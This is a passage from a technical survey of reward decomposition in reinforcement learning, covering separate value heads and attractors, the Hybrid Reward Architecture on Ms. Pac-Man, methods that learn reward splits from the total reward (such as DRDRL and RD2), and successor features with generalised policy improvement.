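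Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if no action is ever worse for any head than losing a turn. This condition may hold in scheduling, where work on one job only delays the others, but it doesn't hold in navigation, where a step towards one fruit is often a step away from another. They also prove that attractors can't occur in deterministic tasks where rewards are never negative and every move can be undone, provided that $\gamma \le 1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This bound is one third for four actions. The maze has no attractors for $\gamma$ up to one half because there is no fruit in the fourth direction.

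A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a fruit ten steps away contributes less than 0.0003 to the value, compared with 0.387 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so a little noise in the reward can hide the fruit's contribution.

Separate Q-learners can still work well on some tasks. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to keep several internal variables in balance. An agent with one deep Q-learner per variable learned from fewer samples than a single network trained on the combined reward. It also needed less deliberate exploration and coped better with disturbances outside its training conditions.

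### Updating every head on the joint choice

The agent can avoid attractors and still learn about the best next action if every head uses the same one. The aggregator first finds the action with the largest sum in the next state, and each head then updates on that action:

$$a^* = \arg\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b), \qquad \text{target for head } i:\; r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*)$$

The targets now add up to the ordinary Q-learning target for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues call this method empathic planning and prove that it converges to the optimal policy if every head sees the full state. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) proves convergence for a wider class of methods, in which each head may also store its values on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one.

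The guarantee doesn't hold under state abstraction. In the maze, fruit C's value under the joint policy depends on which other fruits are left, so a head whose input omits them can only learn some average over those cases.

Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in Pac-Boy, a simplified game in an 11-by-11 maze. Each of 75 cells has a 50% chance of starting with a fruit, and two ghosts move at random. The agent gets +1 for a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but the head for each fruit takes as input only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there.

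With $\gamma = 0.9$, separate Q-learning heads sent Pac-Boy to the middle of the maze, where it stayed until a ghost came near. This method did barely better than a simple linear Q-learner. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it was near-optimal, since heading for the closest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. Heads updated on the joint choice were also near-optimal with $\gamma = 0.9$, although this method lacks the guarantee. They were much less sensitive to reward noise than the separate heads with $\gamma = 0.4$, and still did better when the variance of their own noise was 100 times larger.

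### Heads that evaluate random moves

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, by van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), takes a different approach. The architecture, HRA for short, gives up on estimating the value of a good policy. Each head can instead estimate how much of its component reward the agent would collect by moving at random, while the agent itself still picks the action with the largest sum. Training minimises

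$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(y_i - Q_i(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big], \qquad y_i = r_i + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_b Q_i(s',b;\theta^-),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta^-$ for an earlier copy of them. The important feature of this loss is that every head has its own error. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, there is only an error for the total.

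The random policy makes state abstraction exact in the maze. The chance that a random walker reaches fruit C by a given time doesn't depend on whether fruits A and B are still there, so the head for C doesn't need them in its input. All the heads also evaluate the same policy, which prevents attractors.

The resulting values are far too low, but they can still rank actions correctly. At the centre of the maze, with all four directions equally likely, the heads' values sum to 0.744 for stepping into an arm and 0.648 for staying put, while the best possible value is 1.878. An agent that always picks the action with the largest sum still eats all three fruits by a shortest route.

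This method is not guaranteed to work so well in general. The agent is sure to do at least as well as one that moves at random, but this is a weak guarantee. The method is also too cautious near danger. Laroche and colleagues point out that it would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off. In Pac-Boy, this kind of agent rarely ate all the fruits.

### Ten places for five fruits

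Van Seijen and colleagues first tested HRA on a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each episode began with fruit at five of these locations and the agent at a random position. Eating a fruit gave a reward of +1, and the episode ended when the agent had eaten all five or after 300 steps.

HRA and DQN used the same network, which took as input the agent's position and which locations held fruit. The network had ten heads, one per location, and added their outputs. HRA's training corrected each head separately, while DQN's corrected only the sum. After the same amount of training, HRA needed far fewer steps to collect the fruits. HRA did best with the random-policy target, and DQN did best with its usual target.

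They then removed irrelevant inputs, so that each head received only the agent's position and its own fruit. This improved HRA but made DQN worse. *Decomposing the Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, 2021), a thesis by a member of the HRA team, suggests that DQN did worse because of the missing information. That seems right, since the fruits' optimal values are coupled, as in the three-arm maze. The reduced network can represent HRA's target exactly but not DQN's.

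Two more pieces of designer knowledge helped. A head should always output zero when its fruit is gone. With this built in, each head only has to learn values for the 100 positions instead of the 102,400 possible settings of the full input, and a plain table can replace the hidden layer. In the last version, each head learned how to reach its location whether or not a fruit was there, so it could learn from every episode.

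Laroche and colleagues provide separate evidence that a split target is easier to learn. They put five fruits on a 5-by-5 grid, calculated the correct values directly, and trained a network on 1,000 examples. This removed exploration and estimation errors from the comparison. The network had more trouble learning the optimal total value than the sum of the values calculated for each fruit alone, and it learned fastest when it had a separate output for each fruit. The simpler target gives a worse policy if learned perfectly, but it gave a better one with so few examples. Performance dropped sharply as $\gamma$ approached 1, which they attribute to attractors.

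### From the screen to 1,800 value functions

Ms. Pac-Man has more than 150 objects and four maps. Van Seijen and colleagues wrote a program that found the objects on the screen and put their positions into 11 channels: one each for Ms. Pac-Man, the four ghosts, the four blue ghosts and the bonus fruit, and one for all the pellets. Ghosts turn blue and become edible after Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet.

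HRA learns one value function for each location that Ms. Pac-Man discovers, rather than a new one every time an object appears. Each function estimates the discounted chance of reaching its location by random moves. It is a general value function, which predicts a signal chosen by the designer rather than the game's own reward. It depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, which have about 950 combinations per map, so it fits in a small table. There are close to 1,800 functions across the four maps.

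To get the Q-values for an object, HRA looks up the function for the object's location and multiplies its output by a weight. A pellet has weight 10, so if the function gives 0.6 for going left, the pellet's head outputs 6. Once Ms. Pac-Man eats the pellet, the head outputs zero. For a ghost, HRA switches to a different function whenever the ghost moves. This saves a lot of learning, but HRA treats the ghost as if it were standing still, so it can't anticipate where the ghost will go next.

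### Weighing pellets against ghosts

Pellets and power pellets had weights equal to their points, 10 and 50. Every bonus fruit had a weight of 200, although fruits are worth 100 to 5,000 points, and every blue ghost had a weight of 1,000, although blue ghosts are worth 200 to 1,600.

An ordinary ghost has no point value, but Ms. Pac-Man loses a life when she touches one, which reduces the points she can go on to earn. An agent that learned the total value of its own policy could learn about this loss from experience. HRA's heads can't because each only estimates the chance of reaching a place, so the designers added a penalty of −1,000 for touching a ghost.

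Adding up the heads didn't work well. The agent often repeated the same bad route, so the designers added a head that produced random values for the first 50 steps of each game. Scores then rose to about 10,000 before falling again. When only a few pellets remained, their small positive values were outweighed by the ghosts' large negative ones, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. The designers solved this by rescaling the summed values of all edible objects to lie between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. The last pellet could then count about as much as a whole board of pellets had before. But the result was no longer a sum of component values in the sense of the background section, because a pellet's weight now depended on what else was left to eat.

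Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, show that an additive aggregator works poorly when different people choose the rewards for different heads. In their example, a rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf on a 5-by-5 grid. Splitting the task reduces 15,625 states to 625 for each of two heads. Adding the heads' values works when their rewards are comparable. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf head's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written that head, the rabbit's performance dropped.

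Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed that no aggregator can fully solve this problem. They applied Arrow's theorem about voting, treating the heads as voters choosing among at least three actions. No rule can work for every set of heads, respect unanimous preferences, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each head's values, and prevent one head from always deciding, all at the same time. But if the component rewards add up to the total reward, there is no reason to ignore scale, because it shows how much each source matters. Ms. Pac-Man was difficult because the game provided no reward value for a ghost.

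Simpkins and Isbell instead let the aggregator learn which head should choose the next action, using a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success. Multiplying the wolf head's rewards by 10 then no longer hurt performance. But someone has to design the separate reward, and the aggregator may need to see the full state, which would lose much of the benefit of state abstraction. The aggregator also can't choose a compromise action that neither head ranks first.

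Designers can also set the weights by hand to control behaviour. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains the heads with Sarsa or a close variant and multiplies each head's estimate by an adjustable weight. A weight of zero makes the agent ignore a source, and a negative weight makes it avoid that source. Designers can change the weights after training, but the heads still estimate the consequences of the old policy, as when fruit B's reward changed in the maze.

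### What the score shows

Testers used two kinds of starting position. In the "fixed start" test, the game begins normally after a random number of idle steps. Ms. Pac-Man opens with a pause longer than any of these delays, so every game starts the same way. In the "random start" test, each game begins from a position sampled from human play.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
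| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human tester | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best previously reported agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA trained for about 150 million frames of play. A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method that learns a policy and a value function together, trained for 800 million. Giving A3C the object channels hardly changed its final score, so HRA's advantage doesn't come only from receiving the objects' positions as input.

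It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from splitting the reward, because HRA also had tables for reaching each location, hand-chosen weights, a ghost penalty and special heads for exploration. The experiment didn't include an agent with similar help but an undivided reward. The fruit task isolates the effect of the split much better, but it is a much easier problem. HRA's strong result from random starts shows that it hadn't merely memorised one opening.

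In a separate experiment that did rely on memorisation, Van Seijen and colleagues added a head that recorded the sequence of actions whenever the agent finished a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, this head gave the recorded actions such high values that the aggregator had to choose them. From the fixed start, the agent took fewer than 3,000 episodes to reach 999,990 points, the highest possible score before the counter returns to zero. The human record is 266,330. Van Seijen and colleagues presented this as a way of exploiting the test, and did not use the extra head for any of the scores in the table. The experiment provides little evidence about splitting reward, because replaying a successful sequence in a deterministic game doesn't require any value estimates.

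Some later agents beat HRA's ordinary scores without splitting the game's points by object. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2019) lists results for several agents. Ape-X scored lower than HRA, with 11,255 in the fixed-start test and 6,135 from human starting positions. R2D2, which has a memory of recent frames, scored 42,282 in the fixed-start test. The paper's own agent, MuZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. It scored 243,401 in the fixed-start test and 230,650 from human starting positions, nearly ten times HRA's result in each. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 63,994 for its agent.

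These results show that an agent can play Ms. Pac-Man well without a hand-made split of the reward. Romoff acknowledges that MuZero did better with less knowledge of the game, and says HRA's main drawbacks are that it relies on such knowledge and that its policy may be suboptimal. Splitting the reward could still be useful when experience or computing power is limited. MuZero used 40 of Google's specialised AI chips for each Atari game, whereas HRA's value functions were small tables.

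## Atari games with hidden reward sources: learning the split from total reward

In the Hybrid Reward Architecture, people decided in advance which objects in Ms. Pac-Man mattered and gave each one its own value head. Most agents start without such a split. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine and scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers, but the agent sees only the total reward on each step. If the agent could work out the sources from that total, nobody would have to write a split by hand for each new game.

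### Splits that add up but don't help

The total reward doesn't determine the split. For two sources, we can choose any function as the first component reward $r_1$ and set $r_2 = r - r_1$, so infinitely many splits have the right sum. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small gridworld called Monster-Treasure. The agent receives 2 for reaching a treasure chest and −2 for colliding with a moving monster. If both happen at once, it receives 0, the same as when neither happens.

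| Split | Treasure only | Monster only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Two equal halves | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Everything and nothing | 2, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $r + f$ and $-f$ | 7, −5 | 3, −5 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Monster plus half the treasure, and the other half | 1, 1 | −2, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here $f$ can be any function of the agent's position, and the table uses a square where it equals 5.

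If each head gets half the reward, both learn the same thing. If one head gets all of it, that head faces the original problem and the other has nothing to learn. The function $f$ gives both heads an extra quantity to predict that has no effect on the game. In the last row, the head that predicts the monster's penalty must also track the chest. All of these splits add up to the correct total, so an algorithm needs another principle to reject them.

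### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, proposed that an agent should be able to collect the reward from one source without collecting the others. Let $\pi_i^*$ be the best policy for component $i$ alone, and let $U_i^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted total of component $i$ under policy $\pi$. Leaving out some optional weights, their two objectives are

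$$J_{\text{nontrivial}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{independent}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)\Big].$$

The algorithm looks for the split that maximises how much each policy collects of its own reward component, minus how much it collects of the others.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward of 1 at each end, the episode finishes when it reaches either end, and there is no discounting. If each end is a separate source, each policy collects 1 of its own component and none of the other, so the score is 2. If both rewards are split equally between the two components, each policy collects half a point of each component, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one component contains all the reward, the second policy gets none of its own component wherever it goes, so its behavior is arbitrary. The score is then between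 0 and 1, depending on how often the second policy reaches an end.

This score would not exclude $r + f$ and $-f$. If $f$ were large and positive in the left half of the corridor and large and negative in the right half, one policy would stay on the left and the other on the right, and the score could be as high as we liked. Grimm and Singh prevent this by having a network with outputs $F_i$ divide the total into fractions:

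$$R_i(s) = R(s)\, \frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}}$$

Every component then lies between zero and the total. But this formula can't represent the Monster-Treasure case in which 2 and −2 cancel, since every fraction of 0 is 0. The problem didn't come up in their Atari tests, where they clipped all rewards to between 0 and 1.

To estimate the score, the algorithm has to compare how much reward several policies would collect from the same state, so it resets the environment to that state and runs each policy for 10 steps. A game emulator can reload a saved state, but a physical robot often can't return to an earlier one, for example after dropping a glass.

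Training was also somewhat unstable. If a component shrinks to zero before its policy has learned to collect any reward, the policy has nothing to learn from and the component can stay at zero. In a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner, one run assigned all four corners to a single component, another grouped three together, and a third separated all four. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving extra weight to the component most at risk of vanishing. They also ran the algorithm four times in each experiment and kept the split with the best score, which was a good guide to the split's quality.

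On the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, the method learned splits into 2, 3, 5 and 8 components. A saturation score measured how completely each reward went to one component, with 0 for an even split and 1 when one component gets everything. Average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995. The components mostly corresponded to regions of the screen rather than kinds of event, such as shooting a shark. This follows from the principle behind the split, because an agent can collect the rewards on the left of the screen without collecting those on the right, even if both come from the same kind of object.

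Grimm and Singh then trained a new agent whose only actions were to follow one of the learned policies for one step. In Seaquest and Assault, it learned faster than an ordinary DQN but reached a lower final score. When they changed the games so that only part of the screen gave reward, it still learned faster and reached about the same final score as the DQN. The results in Pacman were less consistent.

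The principle disfavors separating sources that lie on the same route. Suppose the corridor has a coin and, beyond it, a gem, each worth 1. An agent following the policy for the gem has to pass the coin and collects it too, so splitting the reward by object scores at most 1, compared with 2 for rewards at opposite ends. Such rewards are common in tasks where one achievement leads to the next.

### Building the total from several distributions

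*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for resets. Its method, DRDRL, is a form of distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. It builds on Rainbow, a strong distributional agent that assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. DRDRL has two or three heads, and each predicts a distribution for its own sub-return $Z_i$, the return from one hidden source.

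If two sub-returns are independent, the distribution of their sum is the convolution of their distributions:

$$P(Z_1 + Z_2 = v) = \sum_k P(Z_1 = a_k)\, P(Z_2 = v - a_k)$$

For example, let $Z_1$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Z_2$ be 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. The total is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. DRDRL computes this combined distribution and trains it on the total reward, much as Rainbow would.

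Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sub-returns usually aren't independent. Suppose two sources worth 1 each always pay out together, and do so half the time. The total is then 0 or 2 with equal probability. Two independent heads that each predict 0 or 1 with equal probability would wrongly give a total of 1 half the time. The convolution matches the true distribution only if one head predicts a constant and the other accounts for all the variation, which is the everything-and-nothing split again. Lin and colleagues also built a version that models the dependence between heads, but it performed worse. They think the simpler version did better because it effectively learns from more samples.

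Convolution alone would allow many useless splits, so DRDRL adds a term that pushes the heads apart. For each pair of heads, it finds the action $a_i$ that head $i$ ranks highest and the action $a_j$ that head $j$ ranks highest. It then compares the predicted distributions of the total return, written $\mathcal{F}$, for those two actions:

$$J_{ij} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{F}(s,a_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{F}(s,a_j)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = L_{\text{total}} - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}$$

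$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If each head predicts half the total, both always rank the same action highest, so the divergence is zero. The term is a weaker safeguard against one head predicting everything and the other nothing, because a head that predicts a constant ranks an arbitrary action highest, and that action may well lead to a very different total and so a large divergence. DRDRL has some further protection because, with two heads, each can predict only returns between −5 and 5, so neither can represent a large total alone.

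DRDRL never learns component rewards directly. Lin and colleagues recover them afterwards by subtraction, using the expected values of

$$R_i = Z_i - \gamma Z_i',$$

where $Z_i'$ is the sub-return from the next state and action. Since these predictions assume that the agent will keep following its own policy, the subtraction gives component rewards only for transitions that this policy generates. Another agent can't use them as training rewards for arbitrary states and actions. Chance also affects the result. $Z_i$ averages over everything that might happen next, but $Z_i'$ belongs to the one state that did come next, so a lucky transition can look like a negative reward.

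In Seaquest, one recovered reward component dominated when the submarine surfaced to deliver divers and refill its oxygen, and the other dominated when it shot sharks. When Lin and colleagues let the head for each component control the submarine alone, it stayed near the surface under the first head. Under the second, it hunted sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

DRDRL was trained on six Atari games, including Seaquest, UpNDown, Gopher and Asterix, for 25 million steps per run. Its learning curves, averaged over three runs, showed significantly better scores than Rainbow's. Three heads worked better than two in Seaquest and UpNDown, but not in the simpler Gopher and Asterix. Removing the divergence term made a significant difference, even though its weight was so small that a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper had asked whether it was needed.

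It is less clear that DRDRL did better because it had found the sources. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that DRDRL also improved performance with only one source of reward. Some of the gain probably comes from the changed network or the extra training signal.

### Using different parts of the state

RD2, which Lin and colleagues introduced along with Monster-Treasure, evaluates a split by which parts of the state each component reward depends on. In Monster-Treasure, the treasure reward depends on the positions of the agent and the chest, and the monster reward depends on the positions of the agent and the monster. RD2 requires each component reward to depend on as little of the state as possible and on something that the others don't use.

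More precisely, let $s_i$ be the smallest part of the state that predicts component $i$ as well as the whole state does. RD2 measures the size of $s_i$ by its entropy $H(s_i)$, the amount of information it contains, and looks for the split that minimises $\sum_i H(s_i)$ such that no $s_i$ is contained in another. The ban on containment alone excludes all four useless splits in the table, because in each of them one component depends on everything, so its $s_i$ contains the other's.

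Minimising the total is still necessary to remove irrelevant variables. Suppose the floor changes colour at random. We could add a function of the colour to the treasure reward and subtract it from the monster reward. Neither source's set of variables would contain the other's, but both would include the colour unnecessarily.

In a real game, the agent sees an image and not a list of variables. RD2 passes the image through a network to get a set of features, and multiplies them by a mask $m_i(s)$ for each source. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 suppresses a feature. The masks depend on the image because, for example, the monster's mask has to follow the monster around. A small network $g_i$ then predicts component reward $i$ from the masked features $\hat{s}_i$ and the action $a$. The loss has three terms, each with its own weight:

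$$L_{\text{sum}} = \Big(r - \sum_i g_i(\hat{s}_i, a)\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{mini}} = \sum_i \log \sum_l m_{i,l}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log \sum_l \max(0,\, m_{i,l} - m_{j,l})$$

The first makes the components add up to the reward. The second is a substitute for entropy that takes less computation, and it favours small masks. The third favours features that one source uses more than another.

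In a simplified Monster-Treasure with one mask entry each for agent, monster and chest, the ideal masks are (1, 0, 1) for the treasure reward and (1, 1, 0) for the monster reward. Then $L_{\text{mini}}$ is 2 log 2, or 1.39, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is 0. If the total reward is instead split into equal halves, both masks are (1, 1, 1), so $L_{\text{div}}$ contains the logarithm of zero and the penalty is infinite. Minimizing $L_{\text{mini}}$ alone would fail, because it falls without limit as any one mask shrinks to zero. This probably explains why Lin and colleagues found it critical in their experiments to require that sources differ.

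An alternative version of $L_{\text{div}}$ trains an extra network to predict source $i$'s reward from source $j$'s features and penalises source $j$ when the prediction is accurate.

RD2's substitute for entropy is only loosely justified. It comes from the rule that multiplying a quantity by a constant $c$ changes its entropy by $\log |c|$. A NeurIPS reviewer of RD2 pointed out that this rule applies to a single constant, whereas RD2 multiplies each feature by a different number, which may also vary with the state. In practice, a small mask value also doesn't prevent a source from depending on the feature, because a feature multiplied by 0.01 still contains all its information and the next network can multiply it by 100.

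### Recovering 2 and −2 from zero

For the Monster-Treasure test, Lin and colleagues gave RD2 the coordinates of the agent, monster and chest, and trained it on the total reward alone.

| Event | True rewards | RD2's components | RD2's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | 0.08 |

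RD2 can tell the last two cases apart even though both have a total reward of 0. The treasure component doesn't depend on the monster's position, so it has to predict about the same reward for reaching the chest whether or not the monster is there. The same applies to the monster component. After learning from steps where only one of the two events happens, the network can work out the separate rewards when both happen.

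RD2 split rewards less cleanly in the Atari games. In UpNDown, a driving game, RD2 received a reward of 2 when the player's car jumped on another car and 3 when the player's car hit a flag. For two jumps, the components were 1.68 and 0.34, then 1.98 and 0.03. For two flags, they were 0.13 and 2.85, then 0.35 and 2.78. In Gopher, the player earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. RD2 assigned most of the reward for filling a hole to one component, but it split one of the rewards for a gopher into 0.21 and 0.61. That split scores only about 0.5 on Grimm and Singh's measure of saturation.

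Lin and colleagues also trained a value head for each component while RD2 was still learning the split. Each head's update used the action with the largest summed value, which avoids attractors. They tested this agent on Gopher, UpNDown, Asterix and Centipede, again plotting scores averaged over three runs. The agent at first scored below Rainbow and DRDRL because its component rewards were still noisy, then overtook both. Unlike DRDRL, RD2 predicts component rewards for any state and action, so a different agent could train on them.

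A NeurIPS reviewer called the method "dynamics-blind" because it considers only what predicts the immediate reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that compact rewards also lead to compact values, but a compact reward can have a value that isn't compact, as in the ring of computers. In Monster-Treasure, the value of heading for the chest depends on the monster even though the treasure reward doesn't, because an agent that sees the monster in the way will take a detour.

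### What the total reward leaves undetermined

Even RD2's two requirements don't determine a unique split. In Monster-Treasure, both sources depend on the agent's position, so we can add any function of that position to the treasure reward and subtract it from the monster reward. Each component still depends on the same variables, the masks can stay the same, and none of the three loss terms has to change. Adding 1 per step to one fruit's reward and subtracting it from another's, as in the three-arm maze, is a simple case. RD2's results in the gridworld were within 0.16 of the true rewards. Something in its training must therefore have favoured small adjustments, though the stated principle doesn't require them.

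Grimm and Singh's fractions rule out such adjustments, because every component has to be zero when the total is zero. But for the same reason, their method can't separate two rewards that cancel each other out.

The problem remains even if a designer specifies which variables each reward component depends on. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009) study this case in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*. The agent observes only the sum of the components, so it has to solve a set of linear equations with one unknown for every setting of each component's variables. The equations may have many solutions. Their algorithm adds a default guess for each unknown and trusts a prediction only when the guess has little effect on it. It can then predict the total reward accurately without having to determine the components. The total is enough for good decisions,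 but explaining why the agent turned left would also require the components.

If two sources always give reward on the same step, the agent cannot separate them using the total alone. For example, if a chest always contains a ring and a coin that give a total reward of 3, the data fit 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 equally well. Rewards that always come together but on different steps are easier to separate, since the agent sees each amount separately. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests an algorithm called MD3QN in a maze where the agent collects either both of two rewards or neither. MD3QN accurately learned how the two returns varied together, but it received each reward separately as input.

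The number of components is another choice that all three methods leave to the designer. With too few, they have to merge sources. Grimm and Singh's algorithm divided the grid with four rewarding corners into two halves when it had only two components. UpNDown has at least three sources according to Zhang and colleagues, who list 400 points for an enemy car, 100 for a flag and 10 for staying alive. A two-way split has no separate place for the last of these. (These points also make a car worth more than a flag, so RD2's rewards of 2 and 3 aren't simply a rescaled version of them.)

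A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether RD2, if given more components than there are reward sources, would leave the extra ones empty. It can't, because its definition doesn't allow one component's set of variables to be contained in another's, and an empty set is contained in every set. A third component in Monster-Treasure would therefore have to predict something, perhaps an invented reward that another component cancels out.

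The choice of games also limits what the Atari results can show. DRDRL and RD2 both used games already known to have several reward sources. In the summary review of DRDRL for NeurIPS, the reviewer asked how the six games were selected and whether there was "an unconscious bias". A reviewer of RD2 was a little sceptical of its large margin over Rainbow and noted that settings tuned on a few games often don't carry over to others. The reply satisfied that reviewer about the selection, but four games is still a small sample.

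### Later work and other sources of information

Much of the later research uses information that the total reward doesn't contain. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of the reward function and a description of the system, and asks it to rewrite the function so that it returns each named part separately. This avoids the ambiguity if the code already treats the parts separately, but it requires access to the code. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model's prior knowledge to construct several measures of how well a task is going, and a learned function predicts the reward from these measures.

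*LOD* (2025) uses data from many agents. It treats their rewards at each time $t$ as different mixtures of a few shared objectives,

$$\mathbf{R}_t = \Gamma \mathbf{F}_t + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{F}_t$ contains the objectives, $\Gamma$ the mixing weights and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t$ the noise. Agents that weight the objectives differently provide several equations per time step, whereas a single agent has only one.

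Other methods separate reward for narrower purposes. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a reward from demonstrations and divides it into a task-specific part and a remainder that could apply to other tasks. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates reward that the agent can influence from reward that it can't. If the total is a sum of the two, a policy optimal for the reward it can influence is also optimal for the total, so the agent can ignore the rest. This doesn't separate the reward for sharks from the reward for divers. *SLAC* (2025) takes a robot's reward terms as given and learns which of its actions affect each one, so that the value head for avoiding obstacles, for instance, doesn't have to depend on how the robot holds an object.

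Researchers have continued to split Atari rewards by hand. Zhang and colleagues listed the sources in six games and gave them to MD3QN as separate rewards. MD3QN matched or beat a version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture in all six, but in several games it did no better than MMDQN, an agent that predicts only the distribution of the total return. Knowing the sources doesn't guarantee better play, so it is harder to credit the gains of DRDRL and RD2 to the splits they found. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise uses separate "Gopher" and "Ground" rewards to explain an agent's moves.

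*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) compares several ways of learning the joint distribution of returns, using fixed reward splits in the same six games that Zhang and colleagues used. One method predicted these distributions poorly in simpler environments, but agents trained with it still played the Atari games very well. Debes and Tuytelaars suggest that good play may depend mainly on estimating the average return accurately.

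## Successor features: counting events and pricing them separately

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Hybrid Reward Architecture estimated the chance of reaching each place by random moves and multiplied it by the points available there. Successor features extend this idea from random moves to useful policies. The agent learns the discounted event counts described in the background section, multiplies each by the event's current reward, and adds the results.

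Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_e w_e\,\phi_e(s,a,s')$$

Here $\phi_e$ is 1 if event $e$ occurs in the transition and 0 otherwise, and $w_e$ is its price. The successor feature $\psi_e^\pi$ is the count earlier written $N_e^\pi$, or a discounted total if the feature is a quantity such as a distance. The counts obey a Bellman equation:

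$$\psi_e^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_e(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi_e^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

This is the usual equation for Q-values with the event in place of the reward, so any method that learns values can learn counts. In the three-arm maze, the count for fruit B is 0.656 when an agent following the route "A, then B, then C" is one step from fruit A. One step earlier, at the centre, the count is 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590.

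Barreto and colleagues trace the idea to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. This representation describes each state by the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a fixed policy. In matrix form it is $(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$, which the background section uses to turn rewards into values. The maze has seven cells and eight combinations of remaining fruit, so the successor representation needs up to 56 numbers to describe one state. Computing the expected discounted reward from fruit takes only three. Grouping transitions into events reduces how many quantities the agent has to predict, but each prediction still depends on just as much of the state.

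### Changing the price of fruit B

Suppose the agent has stored the counts for two routes, and the price of fruit B then rises from 1 to 5.

| Stored policy | Count of A | Count of B | Count of C | Value if B is worth 1 | Value if B is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.387 | 1.878 | 4.240 |
| B, then A, then C | 0.590 | 0.900 | 0.387 | 1.878 | 5.478 |

The agent can calculate the last column without taking a step, and it should now go to B first. If nobody tells it the new reward for B, it has to estimate the weights from the rewards it receives. This is an ordinary regression problem and much easier than learning new values. The agent still has to eat fruit B at least once to find out that the reward has changed, which could take a long time in a sparse environment.

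Barreto and colleagues' rule for using stored policies is generalised policy improvement, or GPI. At every step, the agent evaluates each action under each stored policy and picks the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. Roughly, the agent could always do as well as the best stored policy by sticking to it, and choosing again at each step can only help. If every estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the guarantee weakens to

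$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

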